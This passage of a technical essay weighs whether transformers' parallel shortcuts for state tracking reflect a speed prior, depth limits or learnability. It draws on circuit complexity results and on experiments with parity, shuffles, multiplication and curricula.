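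They found that training selects networks with a small effective depth, and that this depth rose when they replaced more of the labels with random ones. Random labels follow no rule, so the network has to memorise them, which makes the task harder. A bias towards low depth should produce this result, because networks would use more layers only when the data required it. But the measurement shows the layer at which the answer becomes available, not whether training could have found a deeper solution. Classifying inputs also need not involve a long chain of dependent updates, whereas tracking a state does.

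The second study on the list concerns rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in a function's output. Multiplying many matrices together tends to reduce the rank. The commenter inferred that deep chains of computation become unable to represent high-rank functions, which would favour shallower circuits. The inference is weaker for transformers, because their residual connections let signals bypass the matrices.

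The oldest of the three studies, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), examined residual connections directly by treating image-recognition networks as collections of paths. The signal can go through each block or around it, so a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths. Three blocks give eight paths: one that skips every block, three that use one block, three that use two, and one that uses all three. Fifty blocks give about 10¹⁵ paths with an average length of 25 blocks, and only one path uses all fifty.

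The researchers removed layers from trained networks to test whether the paths depend on each other. The networks behaved like ensembles, groups of models whose combined answer does not rely heavily on any one member. The researchers also measured which paths carried the gradient, the signal that gradient descent uses to change the weights. In a 110-layer network, most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

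*On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) later gave the ensemble picture a more formal basis and included transformers among the architectures it covers. If training mostly improves short paths, a transformer with spare layers might well learn a shallow algorithm. But in Veit and colleagues' networks, training mostly improved short paths because long paths contributed almost no gradient. That makes deep solutions hard to learn, whether or not training would favour shallow ones among the solutions it can reach. The result therefore supports an explanation based on the limits of gradient descent at least as much as it supports a speed prior.

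### A theory of small circuits

Arthur Jacot, a mathematician at New York University, argues in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (2025) that training a residual network is approximately a search for the smallest circuit that fits the data. If he is right, a preference for less computation would be a general feature of residual networks.

The theory compares two measures of a function's complexity. One is the number of logic gates a circuit needs to approximate it. The other is a weighted sum of the sizes of a network's parameters, with more weight on parameters that affect the output more. A network with a low weighted sum can lose most of its connections without changing its output much, and the remaining connections translate into a small circuit. Conversely, Jacot shows how to build small circuits into a network with a low weighted sum.

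The results apply to functions that are hard to approximate, where halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. If functions above that threshold each take the same number of gates to approximate, their average takes at most a constant factor more, however many functions are averaged. This guarantee is a form of convexity, and it does not extend below the threshold. Convexity generally makes optimization easier, so it is a reason to think training could find small circuits despite the enormous number of possible ones. Jacot infers that language models are far above the threshold from the rate at which they improve with more data.

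The two costs match only loosely. A network with the lowest possible parameter cost is guaranteed only to correspond to a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible size. Ignoring constants, if 1,000 gates would be enough, the circuit could have up to a million. Jacot also has not proved that gradient descent minimizes the parameter cost, and names such a proof as a future goal.

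The theory mainly concerns total computation, because it counts gates wherever they are. Half of the proof, however, uses a count that favours shallow circuits. If layer ℓ has n_ℓ gates, the cost is

(Σ n_ℓ^(2/3))^(3/2)

By this count, 1,000 gates arranged in ten layers of 100 come to about 3,200, while the same gates in a single chain come to about 32,000. Jacot thinks this difference is probably an artefact of the proof, though it looks like the preference for low depth that the speed-prior view requires.

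The theory bears more directly on the fourth premise, about search. Jacot notes that a preference for small circuits works poorly on tasks where the right program's running time is much greater than its length. Brute-force search is one such program. Its code is short because it repeats the same instructions, but a circuit has no loops and needs new gates for every repetition. If Jacot is right about training, residual networks would be biased against such searches, including those that examine all candidates at once and so need little serial depth.

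## The view that limited depth forces the shortcuts

Training can only produce algorithms that fit in the network, so a network with few layers will learn a shallow algorithm or fail. Shallow circuits in such a network may therefore not reflect a preference for shallow algorithms. Circuit complexity, the study of how large and how deep a circuit must be to solve a problem, gives exact results about which algorithms fit.

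### Circuits of constant and logarithmic depth

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) defines the size of a Boolean circuit as its number of gates and its depth as the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Size therefore corresponds to total computation, and depth to the number of sequential steps. A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length n and ask how size and depth grow with n.

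Two classes of problems matter for state tracking:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1 (or, in the reverse version, at most k).
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve using gates with at most two inputs and a depth proportional to log n.

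Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, because a logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates can compute a threshold gate.

Parity is in NC¹ because the pairing method computes it, and in TC⁰ because two levels of threshold gates can. For eight bits, the first level has two gates for each of the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7. One tests whether the number of ones is at least that odd number, and the other tests whether it is at most that number. Both switch on if the count equals the odd number, and otherwise only one does. An even count therefore switches on four gates and an odd count five, so a final gate that requires at least five detects an odd count. A string of 1,024 bits needs 1,025 gates but still only two levels.

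### Transformers as constant-depth circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length n. Each position then holds at most c log₂ n bits, for some constant c, so it has at most n^c possible contents. With 1,000 tokens and c = 2, that is about 20 bits and a million possible contents.

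This makes lookup tables affordable. For any function of one or two positions, a circuit can use one AND gate to recognise each possible input and then OR gates to collect the inputs for which an output bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates at the start, this takes three levels whatever the function. The proof turns one transformer layer into five stages:

1. Lookup circuits compute the attention scores between all pairs of positions at once (three levels).
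2. Threshold circuits add up the scores for each position (d₊ levels).
3. Lookup circuits weight the contents of each position by its share of the total (three levels).
4. Threshold circuits add up the weighted contents (d₊ levels).
5. Lookup circuits apply the feedforward stage (three levels).

Here d₊ is the depth of a threshold circuit that adds n numbers, which is constant. Encoding the tokens takes another three levels, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

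3 + (9 + 2d₊) × L

The input length n does not appear. The circuits would be impractically large, since a table for two positions of 20 bits each has about a trillion rows, but their size is still polynomial.

Real transformers use a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32, which is more restrictive than the theorem requires. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond practical levels. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves the bound for S4 and Mamba, which look recurrent because they carry a state along the input but can compute that state in parallel. The bound covers a single forward pass, so it does not apply to a model that reads its own output.

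### Why five objects are hard to track

In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking five shuffled objects is NC¹-complete, meaning that the task is in NC¹ and every other NC¹ problem translates into it. The pairing method shows that the task is in NC¹. The translation is the surprising part, because it means that shuffling five objects can reproduce the calculation of any circuit with logarithmic depth.

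The proof represents a statement as a series of moves that shift all five objects one place around a ring if the statement is true, and cancel out, leaving every object in place, if it is false. Adding a move that shifts the objects one place back gives NOT, because the objects now stay in place when the original statement is true and move when it is false.

AND relies on the order of the moves. Let g be the ring 1→2→3→4→5→1, which sends the object in place 1 to place 2 and so on, and let h be the ring 1→3→5→4→2→1. To compute "A and B", apply four blocks of moves in a row:

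g if A, h if B, undo g if A, undo h if B

If A is false, only h and its reversal remain, and they cancel. If B is false, g and its reversal cancel. If both are true, the object in place 1 moves to place 2, back to place 1, then to place 5 and then to place 3. The combined effect on all five objects is another ring, 1→3→2→5→4→1. Once the places are relabelled, that ring can represent "true" in the next calculation.

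Each AND gate needs four blocks, so a circuit of depth d becomes at most 4^d moves. For a depth of log₂ n, that is at most n² moves, and any other logarithmic depth also gives a polynomial number. The construction fails with four objects or fewer, because nesting these four-block sequences soon produces moves that always cancel.

If a constant-depth threshold circuit could track five objects through shuffles of every length, it could solve every problem in NC¹, and TC⁰ would equal NC¹. If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and polynomial width can track five objects through shuffles of every length. The same limit applies to tasks that contain such shuffles. Merrill and colleagues translated shuffles into chess games in which each move is written only as its starting and destination squares, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the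 Shell Game?* (2026) gives a similar proof for following objects through a video.

A network with L layers that makes one update per layer can process only L symbols. This limit rules out the sequential solution on longer inputs without the theorem, whether or not TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they do differ, even the best parallel shortcut for five objects would also eventually fail as the input grew.

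### What a few more layers buy

The length at which that happens grows exponentially with depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on inputs of length n with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers. They also built a looped version that repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then applies nine more. A million symbols take 169 layers of computation but only 17 layers of weights. Liu and colleagues' tree had needed different weights for every input length and an unusual architecture, and the looped version removes both requirements.

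To see what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of even shuffles of five objects, with lengths of up to 1,024. They varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512. For each depth, they recorded the furthest position at which the best network still had at least 95% accuracy. A straight line fitted the results well (r² = 0.93):

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

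Doubling the length therefore took about five more layers, close to the four in the proof. The table compares the lengths that different numbers of layers can handle:

| Layers | One update per layer | Guaranteed by the proof | Trained networks, from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 23 |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 24 | 24 | 16 | 313 |
| 80 | 80 | 262,144 | not measured |

(The paper's introduction gives about 440,000 symbols for 80 layers because it leaves out a rounding step.)

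Adding width helped much less than adding depth. Each doubling of a six-layer network's width extended its reach by only about seven symbols. If that trend continued, the network would need a width of more than 600 trillion to match the 313-symbol reach of a 24-layer one.

These measurements partly support the depth-limit view. The networks used extra layers to handle longer inputs, which suggests that depth had limited the length they could handle. But the experiment recorded each network at its maximum input length, where layers are scarce by design, so the results can't show what a network does when it has more layers than it needs.

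The fitted line is also not a hard limit. It gives 16 layers for 100 symbols, but Liu and colleagues passed 99% accuracy on even shuffles of five objects at that length with seven layers. The two groups used different training data and measures of success, and the depth that training needs evidently depends on such choices. Mozer and colleagues make the related point that the proof shows a solution with logarithmic depth exists, but not whether training can find it.

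Logarithmic depth is enough for some problems that look harder than state tracking. One is deciding whether any route connects two points in a road network. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer first marks the pairs of points that a single road joins, then the pairs that at most two roads join, then four, and so on. With 32 layers it can handle 128 points. It needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, or about two million for 128 points, so it does a great deal of total computation despite its low serial depth. Transformers with logarithmic depth probably still can't solve some other problems, such as systems of linear equations.

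A network that is too shallow for an exact solution may still come close. Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026), in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, studied state-space models whose individual layers are insensitive to the order of their inputs, a feature that they also attribute to attention. Over a short stretch of input, there is a model with k layers whose error is of the order

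ε^(2^k)

where ε is a number below 1 that measures how strongly the inputs act on the state. If ε is 0.5, one layer gives an error of about 0.25, two layers 0.06 and three layers 0.004. The errors can add up over longer inputs. For sequences of up to T symbols, they also proved that log₂ T + 1 layers can give exact answers, though the size of the state may grow exponentially with T.

A depth limit can therefore push training towards an exact parallel shortcut if one fits within the network's depth. Otherwise, the best available solution is an approximation, which may work well on the training lengths but fail on longer ones.

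### An unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Merrill and colleagues note that theorists cannot yet show that even a single polynomial-time problem lies outside TC⁰. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) still treats the separation as the standard conjecture.

The lower bounds proved so far are far weaker than a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, found a function that two levels of threshold gates cannot compute with n^(2.5−ε) gates, for any ε above zero. This was the first advance on such circuits in about a decade. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ would require ruling out every polynomial number of gates at every constant depth, for a much easier function.

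Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, explain part of why it is hard to prove that TC⁰ is weaker than larger classes. Many proofs of circuit limits find an easily tested property that most functions have but that no function computed by a small circuit has. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no such proof can separate TC⁰ from larger classes, because TC⁰ circuits can compute functions that efficient tests cannot distinguish from random ones.

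Krishnan and Mossel proved, without relying on any conjecture, that neural networks need depth to compute some functions. Their function multiplies n numbers, each chosen by one input bit, and a network of depth d and width w can compute it exactly only if w^d is at least proportional to 2ⁿ. But the result requires infinite precision, and a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute the answer to a great many correct digits.

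In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a different conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that it concerned the running time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. Tracking five objects already takes little time on an ordinary computer, and the open question is how far parallel computation can reduce its depth. The refutation therefore doesn't change what is known about whether TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, although it shows that a widely held conjecture can be false.

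Progress on lower bounds has also been rapid. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI proved that matrix multiplication needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Bill Gasarch points out in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the matrix result applies to arithmetic circuits, and that no corresponding bound has been proved for circuits of logic gates, which define TC⁰ and NC¹.

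The explanation of the shortcuts does not depend on whether TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. If they were, constant-depth circuits would exist for five objects too, so training could find more parallel solutions, but a 16-layer network still could not perform 100 updates one after another.

### When a shortcut is evidence

Whether an observation supports a hypothesis depends on how much more likely the hypothesis makes it. For a speed prior, the rule is

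odds after = odds before × P(shortcut | speed prior) / P(shortcut | no speed prior)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the speed prior, one below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

Suppose a 16-layer network has learned to track shuffles over 100 symbols, and a reader gives the speed prior a 30% chance of being true. The sequential solution does not fit in 16 layers, so any network that succeeds must have learned a parallel shortcut. The probability of finding a shortcut is therefore 1 whether or not the speed prior is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate should stay at 30%. Finding shortcuts in a thousand such networks would not change that estimate.

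Now suppose the network has 120 layers, so that both solutions fit. Suppose also, for illustration, that training produces the shortcut 90% of the time with a speed prior and 50% of the time without one. If the network learns the shortcut, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the reader's probability for a speed prior rises from 30% to about 44%. If it learns the sequential solution, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the probability falls from 30% to about 8%.

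A shortcut in a network with spare depth can be evidence of a speed prior, but it isn't always. The 50% chance of a shortcut without a speed prior depends on what else might produce one. If gradient descent cannot find the sequential solution, or if storing its rule in 100 layers takes too many weights, the shortcut might appear 90% of the time without any speed prior, and the ratio would again be 1.

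The argument concerns the form of the solution. The success of training might be somewhat informative, since a bias towards shallow circuits would help training find one. But Liu and colleagues observed success on all 19 of their tasks, so every explanation has to allow for it.

### Limits and prices

A depth limit rules out solutions that are too deep but doesn't rank the rest, whereas a penalty on depth ranks all the solutions that fit. Suppose three algorithms solve a task equally well but need 7, 15 and 100 layers. A 20-layer network can't implement the 100-layer algorithm, but its depth limit gives no reason to expect the 7-layer algorithm over the 15-layer one. A penalty on every layer used would favour the 7-layer algorithm.

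A depth limit and a speed prior also have different effects when the network gets deeper. With 120 layers, the limit no longer rules out the 100-layer algorithm. If training also favors algorithms that use fewer layers, as it would under a speed prior, the result should still be the 7-layer algorithm. An experiment can therefore detect a speed prior only in networks deep enough to run both algorithms.

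In a large language model, a fixed limit on depth could look like a penalty on using more layers. Tracking a state is rarely the whole task, and later layers have to use the result. If the rest of the task takes 60 layers of an 80-layer model, the tracking has to finish within 20.

Mozer and colleagues give the example of a conversation about a man who goes fishing and drives to "the bank". A model may identify the meaning as "river bank" only in its deeper layers. Its shallow layers cannot use that result when they process later words, so the model may go on to suggest that the man will find a cash machine there. Training on many such texts would reward computing answers in earlier layers, even without a general preference for low depth. This cannot explain the results for networks that Liu and colleagues trained only to track a state, since those networks did not need their layers for any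 other task.

### Short inputs and spare layers

The theorems about TC⁰ describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal warned in 2022 that a transformer might easily solve the problems these theorems cover when the inputs are short. The table above shows how little such results establish about short inputs. For 24 layers, the proof guarantees success on only 16 symbols, fewer than the sequential solution can handle, while trained networks reach about 313. The conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ doesn't rule out a solution at any single input length, because a large enough lookup table always works.

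For short inputs, counting layers is enough to establish that a sequential solution fits, so the depth limit often can't explain a shortcut. A 16-layer network has enough layers to process the first 16 symbols of an input one at a time. If the input is longer, the network may still process those symbols in parallel, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position and a circuit it needs for the hundredth symbol also handles the fifth. But if researchers train the same network only on sequences of ten symbols, no part of the task requires a shortcut, so a shortcut there would need another explanation.

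In Liu and colleagues' experiment with the scratchpad alone, limited depth did not force a shortcut, because the sequential rule needed only one update per forward pass. The networks apparently bypassed the rule anyway.

A depth limit also doesn't explain which shortcut a network learns. For 40 bits, the tree takes six layers, while counting the ones takes one layer if the feedforward stage is wide enough. An eight-layer network has room for either. Liu and colleagues' parity networks made the errors expected from counting, and in those with six or more layers, something other than the limit must have favoured counting. It could be a penalty on depth, or it could be the way attention works at the start of training, since evenly spread attention already computes an average, whereas the tree needs each layer to pick out one specific earlier position.

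Limited depth does not seem to explain some failures. Liu and colleagues' eight-layer networks did badly on shuffles of four objects, although the tree needs only seven layers if their feedforward stages are slightly deeper.

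## The view that shortcuts are what gradient descent can learn

A network with enough layers for a solution may still never learn it. On the learnability view, gradient descent does not find the sequential solution and learns parallel shortcuts instead because they are easier to reach. The absence of the sequential solution would then reflect a failure of optimization rather than a preference for speed.

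### No credit for partial solutions

Parity gives gradient descent little signal, because a network that misses even one relevant bit does no better than chance. In a harder version of the task, the answer is the parity of k of the n input bits, and the network must learn which k bits matter.

In this version, the gradient carries almost no information about the right subset. Let y be the correct answer, written as +1 or −1, and f the network's output. With a squared loss, the only part of the gradient for a weight w that depends on the right answer is the average of

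y × ∂f/∂w

This average measures how strongly ∂f/∂w correlates with the parity of the right subset. The parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so no single quantity can correlate well with many of them. If 16 of 30 bits matter, for example, there are about 145 million possible subsets, and the squared correlations with all of them sum to at most the mean square of ∂f/∂w. For a typical subset, the informative part of the gradient is at most about 1/12,000 of the usual size of ∂f/∂w. Random error in a batch is larger than a signal that small unless the batch contains on the order of 145 million strings.

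*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a general theorem of this kind by Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki. The theorem applies when the subset's size grows in proportion to the input and training uses polynomially many examples and slightly inexact gradients. A model trained this way does hardly better than guessing, even if it could represent the answer.

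The theorem does not cover ordinary parity, where every bit matters and so there is no subset to find. Liu and colleagues also scored their networks on every intermediate state during training, which made their tasks much easier to learn than hidden-subset parity. The learnability view needs a finer measure of difficulty to explain what their networks did.

### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

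One such measure is average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped. It is n for the parity of n bits, grows like √n for the majority vote of n bits, and is 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function is fragile. If its outputs are +1 or −1 and its inputs are very long, even a tiny random change to its weights changes the output by an expected squared amount of at least about

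average sensitivity / n

For parity this is 1, the same error as a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. The weights that compute parity therefore sit in a very narrow dip in the loss, and gradient descent has to reach that dip.

The researchers trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length. The dip became steadily sharper with input length for parity, but it was far shallower and hardly changed for the less sensitive functions. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the sharpness shot up just as the loss fell to zero. Writing out the running parity removed the problem, and the dip stayed shallow even at around 300 bits, because each written step depends only on the previous parity and the next bit.

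This bound explains why parity is hard in one forward pass and easy with written steps. It does not explain why training would favor one single-pass solution over another, because it depends only on the function being computed. Counting, pairing and bit-by-bit updating all compute parity, so they have the same bound. The bound also concerns very long inputs and encoders (transformers in which every position can read the whole input), and it describes the shape of the loss but not the path training takes.

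### How many inputs a signal needs

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that does distinguish between ways of reaching the answer. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the count of each symbol, carry a usable amount of information about the answer. They conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if this number stays constant as the input grows.

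Hidden-subset parity has a globality of k when k is at most half of n. Ordinary parity has almost none, because the count of ones determines it, and Liu and colleagues' parity networks appeared to work by counting. For a long random shuffle of five objects, however, knowing how often each move occurs reveals little more than whether the final order is even or odd. Scoring every intermediate state helps with the shuffle because the state after one or two moves depends on very few tokens. That would explain why leaving out labels hurt Liu and colleagues' networks on the five-object shuffle but not on parity.

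Abbe and colleagues designed a task to isolate the effect. The input lists the connections of a graph that forms either one ring of 2n points or two rings of n points, and the network must decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so a network gains nothing until it combines at least n. The difficulty rose roughly exponentially with n for models of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters. The smallest model failed at n = 7 and above, even after 100,000 updates, each on 512 fresh examples.

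Abbe and colleagues proved that, for a variant with three rings, gradient descent cannot train transformers of polynomial size to beat guessing in polynomial time. Some of those transformers are deep enough to represent the answer, since Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling method finds connections in logarithmic depth, so capacity can't be the whole obstacle. But the proof assumes random position codes and attention in both directions. They note that restricting each position to earlier tokens, as language models do, can make some tasks of high globality easier.

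### Teaching the steps, then taking them away

If training is the obstacle, changing the training should remove it. If a network fails at a task but learns a multi-step solution after researchers change only the examples or the loss, a lack of layers cannot have caused the earlier failure.

Giving a model written steps is not a clean experiment of this kind. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer transformers to combine two known facts about people or things that had never appeared in such combinations. The models scored 100% with written steps and 0% without. But they also wrote the steps at test time, which gave them more serial depth. (The steps did not always help. On a task of finding the one item that meets two conditions, accuracy was 1% with them.)

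Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, avoided this problem by taking the steps away again. They first trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, to multiply numbers by writing out the long multiplication. They then deleted the working a few tokens at a time, from the beginning, and kept training until the model had to give the answer immediately. The table shows the share of products that were entirely correct:

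| Digits in each number | Tokens of working | Ordinary training | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 0% | 99% |

Both versions of the model answer at the same speed because they run the same layers on the same input. The pace at which the working was removed mattered a great deal. On seven-digit numbers, removing 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of eight caused a collapse from which the model did not fully recover. On 11-digit numbers, the method could not remove all the working without losing accuracy.

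In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) repeated the four-digit experiment with a much smaller network of two layers and four attention heads, trained from scratch. Ordinary training got about 1% of the products right, and gradual removal got 100%. A 12-layer network still got about 1% with ordinary training. More data and parameters can help, though, and the paper mentions a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after ordinary training.

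The errors show where training got stuck. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the two factors a and b. To find digit k of the product, a network needs the running sum

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁

where the sum covers all pairs with i + j = k, and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the digit before. The last digit of ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry. In 12 × 34, digit 1 has the running sum 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the network writes 0 and carries 1. Ordinary training quickly learned the digits at the two ends of the product, which depend on few pairs or vary little. It never learned the four digits in the middle, although by then they were the only remaining source of error.

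Bai and colleagues then attached small linear readouts to two attention heads in the second layer and added a penalty to the loss when these readouts failed to predict ĉₖ. This auxiliary loss raised accuracy to 99% without any written steps.

A speed prior does not explain the original failure, because it only ranks solutions that fit the training data, and the ordinary network got about 1% of its training examples right.

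*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to the format. Writing the problem as a line of digits separates numbers that belong together, while a network that works on a two-dimensional grid of digit products needs only 321 parameters. This objection concerns what makes the task hard to learn, so it is compatible with the view that learning was the obstacle.

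### Raising the difficulty gradually

A curriculum presents easier problems before harder ones, which can help even if the model never sees a written step. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, using proofs about invented words. The model receives a starting fact, a goal and a set of rules, and must immediately name the correct next step. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a search must look ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong one.

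Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. When the training problems covered the full range from the start, its accuracy levelled off at about 45%. When the maximum lookahead rose by eight at a time, along with the number of invented words, it reached 98% with the same amount of computation. Training with larger increases stalled, at a lookahead of 192 with increases of 32 and at 128 with increases of 64.

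A model of this size has far fewer than 256 layers, so it cannot be following one link per layer. It must cover several links at once or exploit some regularity in the problems. Progress also slowed as training continued, and a fitted curve levels off at a lookahead of about 324, compared with about 120 for a copy that started from random weights. Both copies have the same number of layers, so depth cannot explain the difference.

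Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, varied serial depth and training separately. Their Abstract Token Curriculum lets a model run several forward passes before answering. Each pass produces a "thought", a list of numbers that the next passes can read, and only the final answer counts towards the loss. The task was to find which of two points connects to a given starting point in a pair of identically shaped trees, at distances of 3 to 16 links. The network had two layers, and guessing gives 50%. The results on 5,000 new graphs were:

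| | Full difficulty from the start | Difficulty raised gradually |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| Extra passes for thoughts | 47.8% | 99.9% |

The extra passes and the curriculum helped only in combination. In the bottom row, the model has the same serial steps available in both cases, so the whole difference comes from training. The right-hand column shows that serial depth also mattered. A two-layer network seems to have needed the extra passes however it was trained.

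The successful network used its thoughts in sequence. When Gatmiry and colleagues replaced the early thoughts with noise but restored one of them to its original value, the later thoughts and the answer came out right. When they corrupted that thought too, the rest of the chain failed. Gradient descent can therefore find a sequential solution when each stage of training requires only one more step. However, the passes share one set of weights, so storing the repeated step takes few parameters.

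Huang, Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for a single forward pass. Their curriculum first shows all the intermediate results of the pairing method for hidden-subset parity, then blanks them out one level at a time. When the hidden subset is 16 of 30 bits, the first layer only has to find the right pairs among 435 possible ones, rather than the right subset among 145 million. They proved that log₂ k layers and a polynomial number of examples are enough for a subset of k bits, and a four-layer network trained this way reached 100% accuracy on the 16-bit task. But the result is less general than an experiment on a standard transformer, because the researchers set the network's gates and attention mask in advance so that each layer handled one level of the tree of pairs.

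These experiments show that networks can fail to learn multi-step solutions they have room for. They are weaker evidence about the sequential solution to state tracking, because the solutions learned in one forward pass were parallel and none of the networks had enough layers to do one step in each. The multiplication networks learned a shallow tree that computes digit products in the first layer and collects them in the second, and the parity network learned pairing. Direct support for the learnability view would require a curriculum that produces the sequential solution in a network that has enough layers for it but learns a shortcut under ordinary training.

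### Deep layers that fail to learn

Huang, Zhu and colleagues describe a training fault in their parity network that affects deep layers in particular. Before training, attention is uniform, so each position averages the bits before it. Random bits coded as +1 and −1 average to nearly 0, which the feedforward stage turns into −1. Most positions then hold almost the same value, which makes them hard for the next layer to distinguish. With ordinary residual connections, these values add noise of order 1/n to the gradient, much larger than its useful part, which is of order 1/n². The preset gates solve this by switching each layer off at positions that belong to another level.

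Large transformers can have a related problem called the curse of depth. Most use pre-layer normalization, which rescales each layer's input but adds the layer's output to a running total that keeps growing. If every layer adds an independent contribution of the same size, the total grows with the square root of the number of layers. The hundredth layer then changes the total by only about a tenth, so it passes its input on almost unchanged. Parameterizations such as CompleteP scale each layer's output and the learning rates according to the network's depth, so that deep layers keep learning.

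A speed prior also predicts idle deep layers, so a fault of this kind can look like a speed prior. Repairing the fault would distinguish the two explanations. If the deep layers then contribute to the computation, they were idle because they could not learn. If they can learn but stay idle, and the network performs just as well, a preference for low depth becomes more plausible.

### Is learnability itself a bias?

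A defender of the speed prior can accept all this and say it makes no difference. On the broad definition, inductive bias includes whatever makes a solution easy to learn, and Hahn and Rofin themselves describe the tendency towards low sensitivity as an inductive bias. If gradient descent reliably reaches shallow circuits first, trained networks will use them, and anyone predicting the networks' behaviour can treat that as a preference for speed.

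A bias towards speed and a bias towards what is learnable predict different things when the training changes. Reordering the examples or adding labels for intermediate results does not change how many layers or operations an algorithm needs. A bias towards speed should therefore rank the same solutions in the same order under any curriculum, whereas under a bias towards what is learnable, the ranking should change with the training signal.

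In the results so far, what the models learned depended on the training signal. GPT-2 Small went from 0% to 99% on nine-digit multiplication with no change in its running time, and the size of the curriculum's steps determined where Qwen3-0.6B stalled. Gatmiry and colleagues proved, for a simplified one-layer model of parity, that a single large training step has at least a one-in-four chance of moving at least 99% of the attention to the latest thought, which offers the easiest route to the answer. The proof assumes that the latest thought already holds the parity of the earlier bits.

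A speed prior could still operate alongside a bias toward what gradient descent can learn. In most of these experiments, networks that didn't learn the multi-step solution failed at the task, so the experiments didn't test whether training favors a faster solution that is equally accurate. But if networks learn shortcuts mainly because gradient descent can learn them more easily, then shortcuts in networks trained on one kind of signal are weak evidence about networks trained on another. Training that rewards intermediate steps could produce deeper computation in the same architecture.

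### Starting at the sequential solution

The most direct test starts the network at the sequential solution, so gradient descent doesn't have to find it. A 16-layer network has enough layers to process a sequence of ten symbols with one update per layer. Researchers could set its weights by hand or use temporary labels in every layer to train it to work step by step. They would then continue with ordinary training and check at intervals how many layers the network takes to compute the tenth state. The sequential solution needs ten layers and the tree needs four.

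If the network moves to the tree even though both solutions fit the data perfectly, training favors the tree. The cause might still be something other than speed, such as the need to store the update rule in ten layers. If the network does not move, the result is harder to interpret, because the gradient is close to zero at any perfect solution and every path to the tree may pass through networks that perform badly. A fair comparison would add noise to training and run the experiment in reverse, starting from the tree, to see which solution the network leaves more readily.

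Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment contains part of this test. In its final stage, the network trains without any intermediate steps, on the same task that ordinary training fails to learn, and it remains accurate. Ordinary training therefore does not destroy the solution, although it fails to find it. But leaving the solution would have raised the loss, so this is little evidence about what happens when a faster solution is equally accurate.

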